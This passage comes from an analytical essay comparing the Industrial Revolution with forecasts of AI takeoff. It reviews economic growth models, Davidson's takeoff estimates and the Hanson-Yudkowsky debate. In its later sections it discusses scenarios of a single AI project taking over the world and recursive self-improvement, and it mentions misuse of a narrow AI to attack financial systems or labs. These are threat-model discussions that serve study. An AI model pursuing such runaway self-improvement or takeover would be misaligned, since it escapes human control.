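| Output per head | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6 times |

Output per head is the best evidence for gradual change. It was already growing before 1760 and sped up only modestly over the following century. Total output sped up more, but about two-thirds of its growth after 1760 came from a larger population. That population growth was part of the break with the earlier economy, since before 1600 it would have pushed incomes down.

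Productivity growth began in the seventeenth century, which supports a gradual start, but its rate at least doubled at some point between about 1770 and 1830, which supports a break. The real wages of ordinary workers changed most suddenly, stagnating for much of the eighteenth century and rising sharply in the nineteenth.

The largest speed-up around 1800 in these estimates of output and productivity is about 6.5 times, in Feinstein's older productivity figures. Hanson's growth modes differ by a factor of 150 or more, but he compares the whole farming era with an industrial growth rate that the world has never reached. A British observer would have seen several smaller changes spread over two centuries. I think the evidence therefore favours a gradual start followed by a moderate break, though the largest estimates of the break come from the older output series and the simplest productivity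 model.

Forecasters usually measure AI takeoff by total output, which is probably the right comparison, because more AI systems could add to output much as more workers did. In Crafts's figures, British output growth rose from 1.0% to 2.0% to 2.5% a year over a century. People at the time could have inferred very little from the slow growth before 1760 about when growth would accelerate or by how much.

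## Growth models in which machines take over tasks

Bouscasse and colleagues attributed part of Britain's faster growth to its escape from dependence on land. Economists use task-based growth models to study what would happen if an economy escaped its dependence on labour. In these models, output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation moves tasks from people to machines.

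Machines have been taking over work since the eighteenth century, yet income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for about 150 years, as Tom Davidson notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Models in which machines take over tasks have to account for this steady growth. Looms, tractors and computers did not make growth keep accelerating, so anyone who expects AI to do so needs to explain why it would be different.

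### Steady growth from continuing automation

The economist Joseph Zeira published a simple task model in 1998, which Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) restate in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. (One of them is the Charles Jones who criticized Kremer.) People do some tasks, and capital, which here means machines, buildings and software, does the rest. Output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

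where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is the weight of the automated tasks. If technology improves at a rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α) in the long run. With g at 1%, that is 1.5% a year when α is one-third and 3% when it is two-thirds.

So growth and the share of income going to the owners of machines should both have risen as mechanization spread, but in the United States they were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

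Zeira's formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. Aghion and colleagues set it below 1. If machines do a share b of the tasks and the elasticity is s, output is

Y = [b × (K/b)^r + (1 − b) × (L/(1 − b))^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s.

K/b is the capital available for each automated task and L/(1 − b) is the labour available for each remaining one. Since s is below 1, r is negative, and the scarcer of the two has the greater effect on output.

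Now suppose that machines are so plentiful that the automated tasks no longer hold anything back. The first term disappears, leaving (1 − b)^(1/r) × L/(1 − b), which simplifies to

Y = L × (1 − b)^(−1/(1−s)).

If machines take over a constant share q of the remaining tasks each year, the share remaining, 1 − b, shrinks at rate q and output grows at about q/(1 − s). Aghion and colleagues find the same long-run growth rate when capital has to be built up through investment.

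With s = 0.5 and q = 1%, growth is 2% a year, and it is still 2% after 200 years, when machines do about 87% of the tasks. Each year machines take over fewer tasks than the year before, but the workers this frees move into a shrinking set of remaining tasks, so the proportional gain stays the same. Two centuries of mechanization can therefore coexist with steady growth.

The model also explains why the owners of machines don't end up with all the income. When machines make a good cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as has happened with food. Spending shifts towards work that improves slowly, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the share of tasks done by machines approaches 100%, while capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's explanation is instead that people invent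 new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones.

By the same formula, British income growth of 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870 would correspond to machines taking over about a quarter of 1% of the remaining tasks each year. The Industrial Revolution would then be a rise in this share, q, over several generations to the 1% or so that gives modern growth. This is only an illustration, since automation wasn't the only thing raising British incomes. The model also doesn't explain why q rose, because Aghion and colleagues take the pace of automation as given. They suggest that AI may be the next phase of the process that steam and electricity began, "rather than a discrete break".

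### How much partial automation can achieve

However good machines become at a share b of the tasks, output can't exceed its level with unlimited machines, which is (1 − b)^(−1/(1−s)) times what people would produce without machines. At s = 0.5, the exponent is −2, so the limit is 4 times when machines do half the tasks and 100 times when they do 90%.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling, s = 0.3 | Ceiling, s = 0.5 | Ceiling, s = 0.67 |
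|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Increasing the share of tasks that machines can do from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling by the same factor as increasing it from zero to 90%. An AI that could do most tasks perfectly might therefore affect output much less than one that could do nearly all of them. The result also depends heavily on s, which economists have to estimate from periods when machines did much less than forecasters expect AI to do.

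Past progress in computing fits the idea of a ceiling. Aghion and colleagues calculate that computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), similarly notes that today's desktop machines have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive.

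### When machines can do every task

The ceiling disappears when b reaches 1. For example, an economy with s = 0.5 might have automated almost all tasks and grow at 2% a year. If it invests 21% of its output and its capital wears out at 5% a year, its capital settles at three years' worth of output (0.21 divided by 0.07). Capital earns a third of all income, and people earn the other two-thirds by doing a tiny fraction of the tasks.

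If machines become able to do those last tasks as well as they do the others, labour no longer limits output. In the model's units, output then equals the capital stock, so output triples at once. It then grows at 21% − 5% = 16% a year, because all investment goes into machines that can produce more output without workers. If technology also improves by 2% a year, growth starts at 18% and passes 30% after about 23 years.

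Growth can accelerate much faster if machines also do all the research. Aghion and colleagues write the yearly addition to technology as K × A^φ, where K is capital, A is the level of technology, and φ is above 0 if past discoveries make new ones easier and below 0 if they make them harder. With φ above 0, income in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. If people still do some essential research tasks, the number of human researchers eventually limits discovery. Automating another batch of research tasks then raises incomes, but it does not permanently raise the growth rate unless φ is at least 1.

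They also point out that full automation may not be enough. Discoveries seem to be getting harder to make, which suggests a low φ, and an AI would have to search the same pool of undiscovered ideas as people. Physical limits could also hold back essential tasks. Computers have improved enormously, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics leaves them little room to improve further.

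Full automation is necessary only if the elasticity is below 1. Aghion and colleagues show that with an elasticity of exactly 1, income can become infinite in finite time when machines do only half the tasks in both production and research, if ideas raise output strongly enough.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Davidson asked in 2021 whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, which he called explosive growth. At that rate, the economy would double in less than three years. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated an 80% chance that AI would make output grow at 20–30% a year by 2100, and he was checking whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss such forecasts.

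He starts from two trends that point in different directions. The leading economies have grown at a steady 2% a year, while growth in world output has accelerated over the long run, first passing 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took thousands of years and the second only a few centuries, so a naive extrapolation has growth reaching 30% a year within a few decades.

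Davidson reconciles them through the loop between people and ideas, which on his account broke around 1880. AI that could replace workers and researchers would restore it. He gives two further arguments:

- Growth models designed to explain the steady growth of recent times typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively.
- The pace of growth has risen a great deal over history for reasons that people don't fully understand, so 120 years of steady growth isn't enough to rule out another rise.

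The first of these does not use ancient population figures, so Garfinkel's criticism of that data mostly does not apply to it. But it depends on AI replacing people in nearly all tasks, which is the point in dispute.

Davidson reports a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. The organizers had shown them only twentieth-century growth, had not mentioned AI, and had not asked about unlikely outcomes. Davidson concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain. He also finds stagnation highly plausible, because population growth is slowing, which will probably slow growth in the number of researchers.

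### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, roughly a tenth of the total.

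He then uses a single quantity, effective compute, to measure how advanced an AI system is. It is the computation used to train the system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is indirect. The compute needed for full automation sets an upper limit on the gap, and differences in brain size among people and animals suggest much smaller gaps.

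The length of the takeoff is the size of the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute grows fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once the largest project can no longer increase its share of the world's AI chips. The average is about tenfold every two years, so crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
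|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Human investment modelled more carefully, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| The same, with AI speeding up research and output | 5 |
| Median of simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs | 3 |

AI's help cuts the time from 12 years to 5. As AI automates tasks in software and chip research, software and chips improve faster. AI also raises output, which pays for larger training runs. The median time in the simulations is shorter still, partly because a gap of 10,000 or more is impossible if full automation needs little more compute than existing systems use, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

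Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* quotes Davidson's rough calculation of how strong the loop could become once AI can do every cognitive task. He assumes that 20,000 good researchers now take two years to double the quality of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. If a doubling is 100 times harder by then, it takes 4 million years of work. A tenth of the computers that trained that AI could run about 100 million copies of it. Davidson says the doubling would take about a month, though his figures give about two weeks. He expects AI to then become far better than people at nearly every cognitive task within a year.

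The calculation ignores bottlenecks, such as experiments that need scarce chips. The full model includes them through the elasticity of substitution, which Davidson sets at about 0.67 (r = −0.5). Astral Codex Ten reports that only very pessimistic settings for bottlenecks, or for how well researchers can work in parallel, remove the sudden acceleration from the model. The blog says such settings don't really match what economists observe elsewhere, though an economy with 100 million artificial researchers might not resemble anything they have observed.

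Takeoff in this model is continuous because each increase in effective compute lets AI do a few more tasks, and fast because effective compute grows tenfold in a couple of years even before AI helps much. The model shows that a continuous takeoff could take only a few years. It provides no evidence against a jump, because Davidson assumes that capabilities improve smoothly with compute and software. The model also leaves out training data and delays in putting AI to use.

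Davidson adjusted his estimates to account for some of these gaps. His simulations give a range of 0.8 to 12.5 years between the 10th and 90th percentiles. He widened this to a personal range of 0.3 to 20 years and kept the median at 3 years.

His dates have held up less well than his method. He guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI around 2034 and that spending would then rise at a roughly wartime pace. In mid-2023, Astral Codex Ten described this as far too late. His median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model with the same training requirements. But Cotra had by then moved her own estimate to about 2040.

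### What Davidson takes from industrialization

The 2023 work uses the Industrial Revolution mainly as a yardstick for how abruptly growth can change. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson compares successive doubling times of world output in Roodman's data. The doubling time fell from 539 years around 1500 to 223 by 1820, 83 by 1870 and 33 by 1913, shrinking by a factor of 2.4 to 2.7 each time. On a smooth curve with Roodman's B of 0.55, the factor would be only about 1.5, and it has been below 2 for every doubling since 1913.

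Davidson calls a takeoff fast if any doubling takes at least four times as long as the next, which corresponds to failing Christiano's four-year test, and slow if no doubling takes more than twice as long as the next. Industrialization falls in between. His best guess for AI is that one or two of these ratios will be 3 or 4, somewhat more abrupt than industrialization, and that later ones will be slightly below 2. He puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%, but also thinks it plausible that no ratio will reach 2.

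If AI shortened each doubling time by the industrial ratio of about 2.5, starting from 24 years, the next three doublings would take roughly 10, 4 and 1.5 years. The proportional changes would resemble those of the nineteenth century, but all three doublings would take about 15 years instead of several centuries.

Output may also lag behind AI's abilities. In Davidson's model, if the stock of machines and the level of technology are fixed, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold, because tasks such as building a house also require materials and equipment. This is one reason he trusts his forecasts of what AI could do more than his forecasts of growth.

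### Letting investors respond

In Davidson's model, spending on AI follows assumptions that he chose. The research group Epoch AI tried to derive that spending in *GATE* (2025), a model that users can run with their own assumptions. In *GATE*, investment produces effective compute, compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many copies of it can run, and the resulting output pays for more investment. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to spend on chips, data centres, research and ordinary capital to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

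The model's planner knows what AI will be able to do, so it invests as soon as investing is worthwhile. Rapid expansion is expensive, though, which slows the takeoff. Users can instead assume that investors are uncertain about AI, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment and slow automation. They can also assume that society invests too little because developers don't capture all the benefits of their research.

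*GATE* also lets users choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force. If they leave, the labour on each remaining task stays the same, and the exponent in the formula for the output ceiling changes from −1/(1 − s) to −s/(1 − s). At s = 0.5, this lowers the ceiling at 90% automation from 100 times to 10 times.

The model assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it can't represent the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo think kept growth steady. It also leaves out the supply of training data and productivity growth unrelated to AI. It is more useful for seeing which assumptions produce explosive growth than for estimating how likely such growth is.

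### Does explosive growth need a knife edge?

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond argues that explosive growth in the models depends on assumptions too delicate to trust. He first considers the case in which AI has replaced all labour and output depends on capital raised to the power α. If α is exactly 1, accumulating capital can sustain growth for ever. If α is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually stop growth, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite.

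Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose review of the arguments Hammond was criticizing, answer that technology improves too, because some of the extra AI workers do research. They use an estimate from earlier work that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If α is 0.68, doubling the capital, including the AI workers, directly raises output by a factor of 2^0.68, or about 1.6. Together the two effects double output, so growth doesn't fade. If α is above 0.68, growth accelerates.

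So explosive growth requires α only to be within a fairly wide range. After full automation, α falls below 1 only because of inputs in fixed supply, such as land. In medieval England, land's weight in production was large enough to rule out explosive growth, but it fell a great deal during the Industrial Revolution.

Hammond's better objection is to the 0.32 figure. It already allows for research getting harder (research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years), but it comes from an economy in which people did the research. Hammond expects the return to fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers rises, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Nobody has data on how much one more researcher adds when ten million are already working on a problem.

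He also doubts that people could consume so much. Once pizza is superabundant, for example, customers will want something else. This limit on consumption matters less for a takeoff, because data centres and weapons also count as output. But Hammond argues that if an economy kept building capital without enough consumers, its profits would collapse.

Following Philippon, he expects AI to raise the constant amount by which productivity increases each year. Growth would be much faster for a while and then slow down again. He struggles to imagine growth staying at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China's sustained growth of about 10% a year as evidence that very fast growth is possible, but Hammond replies that China was catching up from a much lower level.

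### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American data to argue for slow acceleration. They call tasks "weak links" because the least productive ones limit overall output. They set the elasticity at 0.3, lower than Davidson's 0.67.

To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. For American private business, they put the share of automated tasks at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The remaining share therefore shrank by about 1.7% a year. With s = 0.3, the formula q/(1 − s) gives growth of about 2.5% a year, fairly close to the actual rate.

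They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of productivity growth from then to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving at the same rate. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

The authors call their measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. For private business, the yearly gap between machines and people is at least 3.6 points in the main estimate. If automation happened at half the rate that ChatGPT reported, this lower limit falls to 0.1 points.

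They then ask how much AI could raise output if it did certain tasks infinitely well. Software is about 2% of the economy, and automating it completely would raise output by about 2% at s = 0.5 and less than 1% at s = 0.3. Automating all cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18% at s = 0.3.

This last figure assumes that the displaced workers don't move to other tasks. Suppose instead that the economy divides equally into cognitive labour, physical labour and capital, and that cognitive workers become as productive in physical jobs as the workers already there. Physical labour then doubles, and output rises by about 48% at s = 0.3 and by 100% at s = 0.5. Even these gains are small compared with what people claim for AI that can do all cognitive work.

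In their forecasts, automation produces ideas, and ideas allow more automation. The result depends on how fast machines improve:

- If machines improve at the rate seen in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 income per person is 13% higher than on a constant trend.
- If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

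Growth doesn't jump in either case. Firms switch from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and the gain comes afterwards as the machine improves. The fast case also overstates growth in 2020, at 4.2% a year, about double the actual rate.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3%, or only approach full automation. In the long run, these assumptions lead to explosive growth, stagnation or something in between. In the slow case, however, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Economic statistics could therefore look ordinary for decades without showing whether machines will eventually do the last tasks, and so whether growth will explode.

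Their model also has a knife edge. Growth explodes if Φ, a measure of feedback, is above 1, and if Φ is below 1 it settles at Φ × n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year. Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. Growth would settle at 19% a year with Φ at 0.95, although the economy would take a very long time to get there, and at 9% with Φ at 0.90. The modest forecast for 2075 is much less sensitive to Φ than the eventual outcome is.

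The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed. The February abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), puts machines' advantage at at least 5 percentage points a year, and the March version lowers this to 3. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a March talk, attributes about half of past growth to automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes figures of 4% higher output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100.

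Coey thinks weak links are largely what divides economists from AI researchers. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor accepts much of what Jones says but thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post gives growth in the fastest scenario as 13% by then, compared with 9.6% in the March version.

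Most of this disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks. Davidson also allows for bottlenecks, but in his central case AI goes from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in three years, so the bottlenecks don't have long to hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti's slow case assumes that automation continues at the pace of the past seventy years. The historical record supports that pace for the kinds of machines that have existed so far, but it can't show whether AI will keep to it.

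Weak links may also make output a poor warning of danger from AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they delay the large economic gains until machines can do the vast majority of tasks, but may make the dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link is enough to damage the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

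## The Industrial Revolution as a precedent for sudden change

People who think the Industrial Revolution was sudden usually mean that the way the economy grew changed within a relatively short time. In their view, growth had been slow for thousands of years until something removed a barrier or started a new feedback loop. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls this change a phase transition.

People who read industrialization this way often do not expect a sudden AI takeoff. Garfinkel leans towards a phase transition, which he thinks gives less reason to expect explosive growth than an accelerating curve would. Hanson expects the next growth mode to arrive very quickly, but in 2008 he doubted that one small AI project could take over the world. Yudkowsky, who expects a far more abrupt takeoff than either of them, argues mainly from human evolution and from how self-improvement would work.

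### Garfinkel's reasons for a phase transition

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel could not use ancient population data to choose between a phase transition and a long acceleration. In a comment under it, he gave five other reasons for leaning towards a phase transition, and said he was presenting only one side.

Most prominent economic historians appear to think that the way economies grew changed during the Industrial Revolution. Joel Mokyr points out that earlier breakthroughs, such as the water mill and the printing press, often transformed one industry, after which progress slowed or stopped. The advances in cotton, iron and steam after 1760 instead led to a self-reinforcing stream of invention, in which practical and scientific knowledge improved each other. Robert Allen attributes the start to Britain's high wages and cheap energy, which made it profitable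 to invent labour-saving machines there. The machines raised productivity and then wages, which made it worth inventing more of them.

Garfinkel says he isn't widely read in this field. The historians he quotes disagree about the cause, which matters for judging whether AI could have the same effect.

His next reason is that the Industrial Revolution happened in a small place, with Britain producing a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions. China was about as advanced and had something like 30 times as many people, yet historians typically think it made negligible technological progress in the same period. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth sped up because more people had more ideas. Kremer's model avoids part of the problem because it covers everyone whose ideas eventually reach each other and doesn't predict which country goes first. Garfinkel quotes Acemoglu's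 reply that a theory based on scale should also explain where and when modern growth began, and that existing ones don't.

Differences between countries today also suggest that something other than scale can hold growth back. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, even though the two had a lot in common. Garfinkel thinks similar barriers may once have held back every country. Before industrialization, for example, no country could copy technology or attract investment from a very rich one, because none existed.

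Economists can also build models that produce a phase transition. In one kind, industry overtakes farming only when technology reaches a certain level, and growth then speeds up. In another, weak property rights limit growth by reducing the reward for innovation. Garfinkel doesn't endorse any of these models and uses them only to show that a phase transition is a coherent idea. They partly address Roodman's complaint that nobody had written down simple equations for growth that happens in episodes. He wanted to explain a series of episodes, though, and these models explain only one transition.

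Finally, Garfinkel argues that growth had different causes before and after industrialization. Between AD 200 and 1800, much of China's growth seems to have come from new crops, such as early-ripening rice and later American plants, and from draining marshes, terracing hills and expanding markets, with better machines contributing much less.

Energy was limited too, until fossil fuels removed the constraint. Before then, almost all of it came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. A waterwheel could power only what stood next to it, since nobody could store or transmit its energy.

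I find the argument about energy the most convincing of the five, because it identifies a barrier and explains how people overcame it. But it doesn't show that the change was brief. By Wrigley's figures, the shift to coal was well under way long before factories appeared.

### Unchanging rules and an abrupt curve

Growth can change suddenly without a change in the process that produces it. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, reproduce the long stagnation and the sudden takeoff with a process that they think has been the same for at least 200,000 years.

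In their model, people create new goods by modifying an existing one or by combining several, as inventors combined the glider and the internal combustion engine to make the aeroplane. If M is the number of kinds of goods, the number added in each period is

P × (α₁ × M + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + α₄ × groups of four).

P and the α's are constants, so any given combination has the same small chance of producing something valuable. Only the number of combinations changes. With 50 kinds of goods, there are 1,225 possible pairs and about 230,000 possible groups of four. With 100, there are 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million groups of four. The variety of goods therefore grows very slowly for a long time and then extremely fast.

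Koppl and colleagues offer this as an alternative to explanations that rely on a special cause, such as Calvinism or England's Glorious Revolution, none of which has won general agreement. In their account, a takeoff was certain to happen eventually, and England was largely an accidental location for it. Rulers who seize other people's goods discourage invention and so lower P, which delays the takeoff but can't prevent it.

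The model's fit to history is weaker evidence than it looks. Koppl and colleagues chose the parameters to match world output from AD 1 to 2015, and they took world population from Kremer's estimates and census figures instead of deriving it. Part of the sharp rise in simulated output therefore comes from the population data. A takeoff is also certain in the model because the number of goods can only rise. Calling the takeoff's location an accident doesn't fully answer Garfinkel's point about China, because if everyone had been equally likely to start it, the odds would have favoured China over Britain by about 30 to 1.

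The model also implies that an unchanging process could give people very little warning. Doubling the variety of goods makes the number of groups of four about 16 times as large, so the percentage growth rate of variety rises about eightfold. If population is fixed and capital keeps pace with output, the model's formula for output then gives a B of about 2 in the accelerating curve, g = s × y^B. Roodman's estimate was 0.55, and an economy with a B of 2 only just passes Christiano's four-year test. If people could combine goods only in pairs, B would be about 0.67 and growth would accelerate much more gently. The takeoff is therefore more abrupt when people can combine more goods at once, and Koppl and colleagues simply assume a maximum of four.

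Other growth models also pass from stagnation to modern growth without an outside push. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Charles Jones, 2001) combines elements of both readings. The loop between people and ideas operates throughout, but better rewards for inventors also help bring about modern growth. Garfinkel acknowledges that the two readings are far from mathematically precise and that it isn't entirely clear what would make one truer. I think the useful distinction for AI is how quickly growth changes, and both kinds of model allow a wide range of speeds.

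### From one change of regime to another

Garfinkel thinks a future growth explosion is less likely if the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition than if it was part of one long acceleration. If a single process accelerated growth for ten thousand years, we should expect growth to accelerate again once something restores that process. If growth sped up because a barrier fell in the eighteenth century, another speed-up requires another barrier and something to remove it.

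A commenter suggested that there might be no further jump. Perhaps there are only so many transformative inventions, and people discovered most of them in the past 200 years, so growth would fall back towards zero as they ran out. A single past transition is consistent with this possibility too.

Besiroglu uses the Industrial Revolution more modestly. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk about AI and explosive growth, his opponent argues that economists leave things out of their models, and that omissions that are harmless in ordinary times may matter a great deal under conditions far outside experience. Besiroglu replies that accelerating growth probably does have precedents, since the economy grows much faster now than it did before industrialization. His reply is enough to answer someone who thinks growth can never change much, but it doesn't show that AI will change it or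 how long the change will take.

The main weakness in the argument from industrialization to a sudden AI takeoff is that industrialization took so long. Suppose growth in income per head rose from 0.2% to 2% a year over two centuries. The growth rate would then have risen by about 1.2% of its value each year, reaching only 0.25% after 20 years. This change looks sudden on a chart of ten thousand years but would have been imperceptible to anyone living through it. A forecaster who argues that AI could raise growth from 2% to 20% within ten years has to explain why this tenfold increase would happen about 20 times faster.

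Hanson's explanation, that transitions get shorter as economies double faster, rests on very few cases. The other explanations come from models of what AI can do, so they don't depend on the Industrial Revolution.

### Patel and Karpathy on the growth trend

This disagreement came up in an October 2025 interview between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI. Karpathy said that an intelligence explosion had already been going on for decades, as part of centuries of automation. He said he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and couldn't find them, because each technology spread so slowly that its effects disappeared into the overall trend. He expected AI to do the same and growth to stay at about 2% a year.

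Patel asked which trend he meant. The growth rate has been roughly constant for the past two or three centuries, but it has risen enormously over the whole of human history. Patel thought AI that could really replace a worker would differ from earlier technologies because it would be labour itself, as if the world had gained billions of people who could start companies and invent things. He cited Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had many capable people and relatively little capital, and where growth had exceeded 10% a year for decades.

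Karpathy objected that Patel was assuming a discrete jump with no historical precedent. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution was such a jump, with growth rising from 0.2% to 2%. Karpathy said he was a little suspicious of records from before the Industrial Revolution but had no strong opinion.

Patel then qualified his claim, saying that a close look at 1770 or 1870 wouldn't reveal one crucial invention and that he expected the same of AI. His "jump" is therefore a move to a faster growth mode, which could pass continuously through intermediate growth rates. The two men disagree mainly about how fast the economy will eventually grow.

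A different problem with Karpathy's evidence is that it comes almost entirely from after industrialization. Steady growth within one regime can't show that the regime will last, just as a thousand years of slow growth before 1700 didn't show that growth would stay slow. He has a stronger case for doubting that AI will soon be able to do everything a person can. He expects it to do some things, fail at others and spread gradually.

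Commentators on the interview were divided. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls Karpathy's position on growth indefensible, partly on the grounds that his position denies the premise that AI will match or surpass people. The writer Robin Sloan (2025), in *Karpathy's keel*, shares Karpathy's doubts that the Industrial Revolution was a discontinuity.

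A few months later, Jones and Tonetti published work on weak links that offers an explanation for what Karpathy noticed. Their slow case resembles Karpathy's forecast, and their fast case is much closer to Patel's but still has no jump.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange.

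Hanson observed that people use tools to improve other tools, and that sometimes a group of tools improves together unusually quickly, in what he called a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually end soon, and he thought that no more than three in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to keep its improving tools to itself until it can dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

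Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should be different.

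Hanson used the Industrial Revolution as evidence of how the gains from a major change tend to be distributed. He thought that competitors differed much less in their success during the farming and industrial revolutions than when life began, when one form seems to have eliminated all others. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily by then, partly because people shared more standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson's view of AI in similar terms, with inventors moving from gears to the steam engine to the railroad over decades and no single moment when industrialization happens.

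Yudkowsky dismissed the comparison in his replies in these opening posts. He wrote that UberTool would need an invention as important as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, but that farming set "too low a standard". He also asked Hanson what distinguished Engelbart from the two successful world takeovers in history, by which he didn't mean farming or industry. He agreed that all of Hanson's factors affected how unequal the outcome would be, but he focused mostly on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson answered that he couldn't see why AIs would have more of this advantage than teams of people with tools.

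Engelbart's failure is only one case, and his tools never improved the brains of the people who used them. The comparison would be much weaker if an AI could improve whatever does its thinking. But the argument would then depend on whether self-improvement works as Yudkowsky expects, which cannot be learned from the history of farming or industry.

### Yudkowsky's threshold

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general speed-up in economic growth. In an intelligence explosion, an AI builds a smarter version of itself, which builds a smarter one still. Hanson's economy of emulated human brains doubles within months, but Yudkowsky notes that it contains no agent smarter than any existing person.

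He introduces the central question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each of the early steps, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. After the last step, each neutron led to 1.0006 others on average, and the number doubled every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay. If the average had reached 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Raising the average by roughly 0.6% would thus have made growth about 1,200 times as fast.

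Yudkowsky uses a nuclear pile to define three possibilities for an AI that reinvests its gains in improving itself, though he says he doesn't mean that an intelligence explosion should resemble a nuclear reaction. The improvements could fizzle out. They could continue at about the pace of the world economy, which he takes to be roughly Hanson's view. Or each improvement could lead to a much larger one, and the AI's ability would explode.

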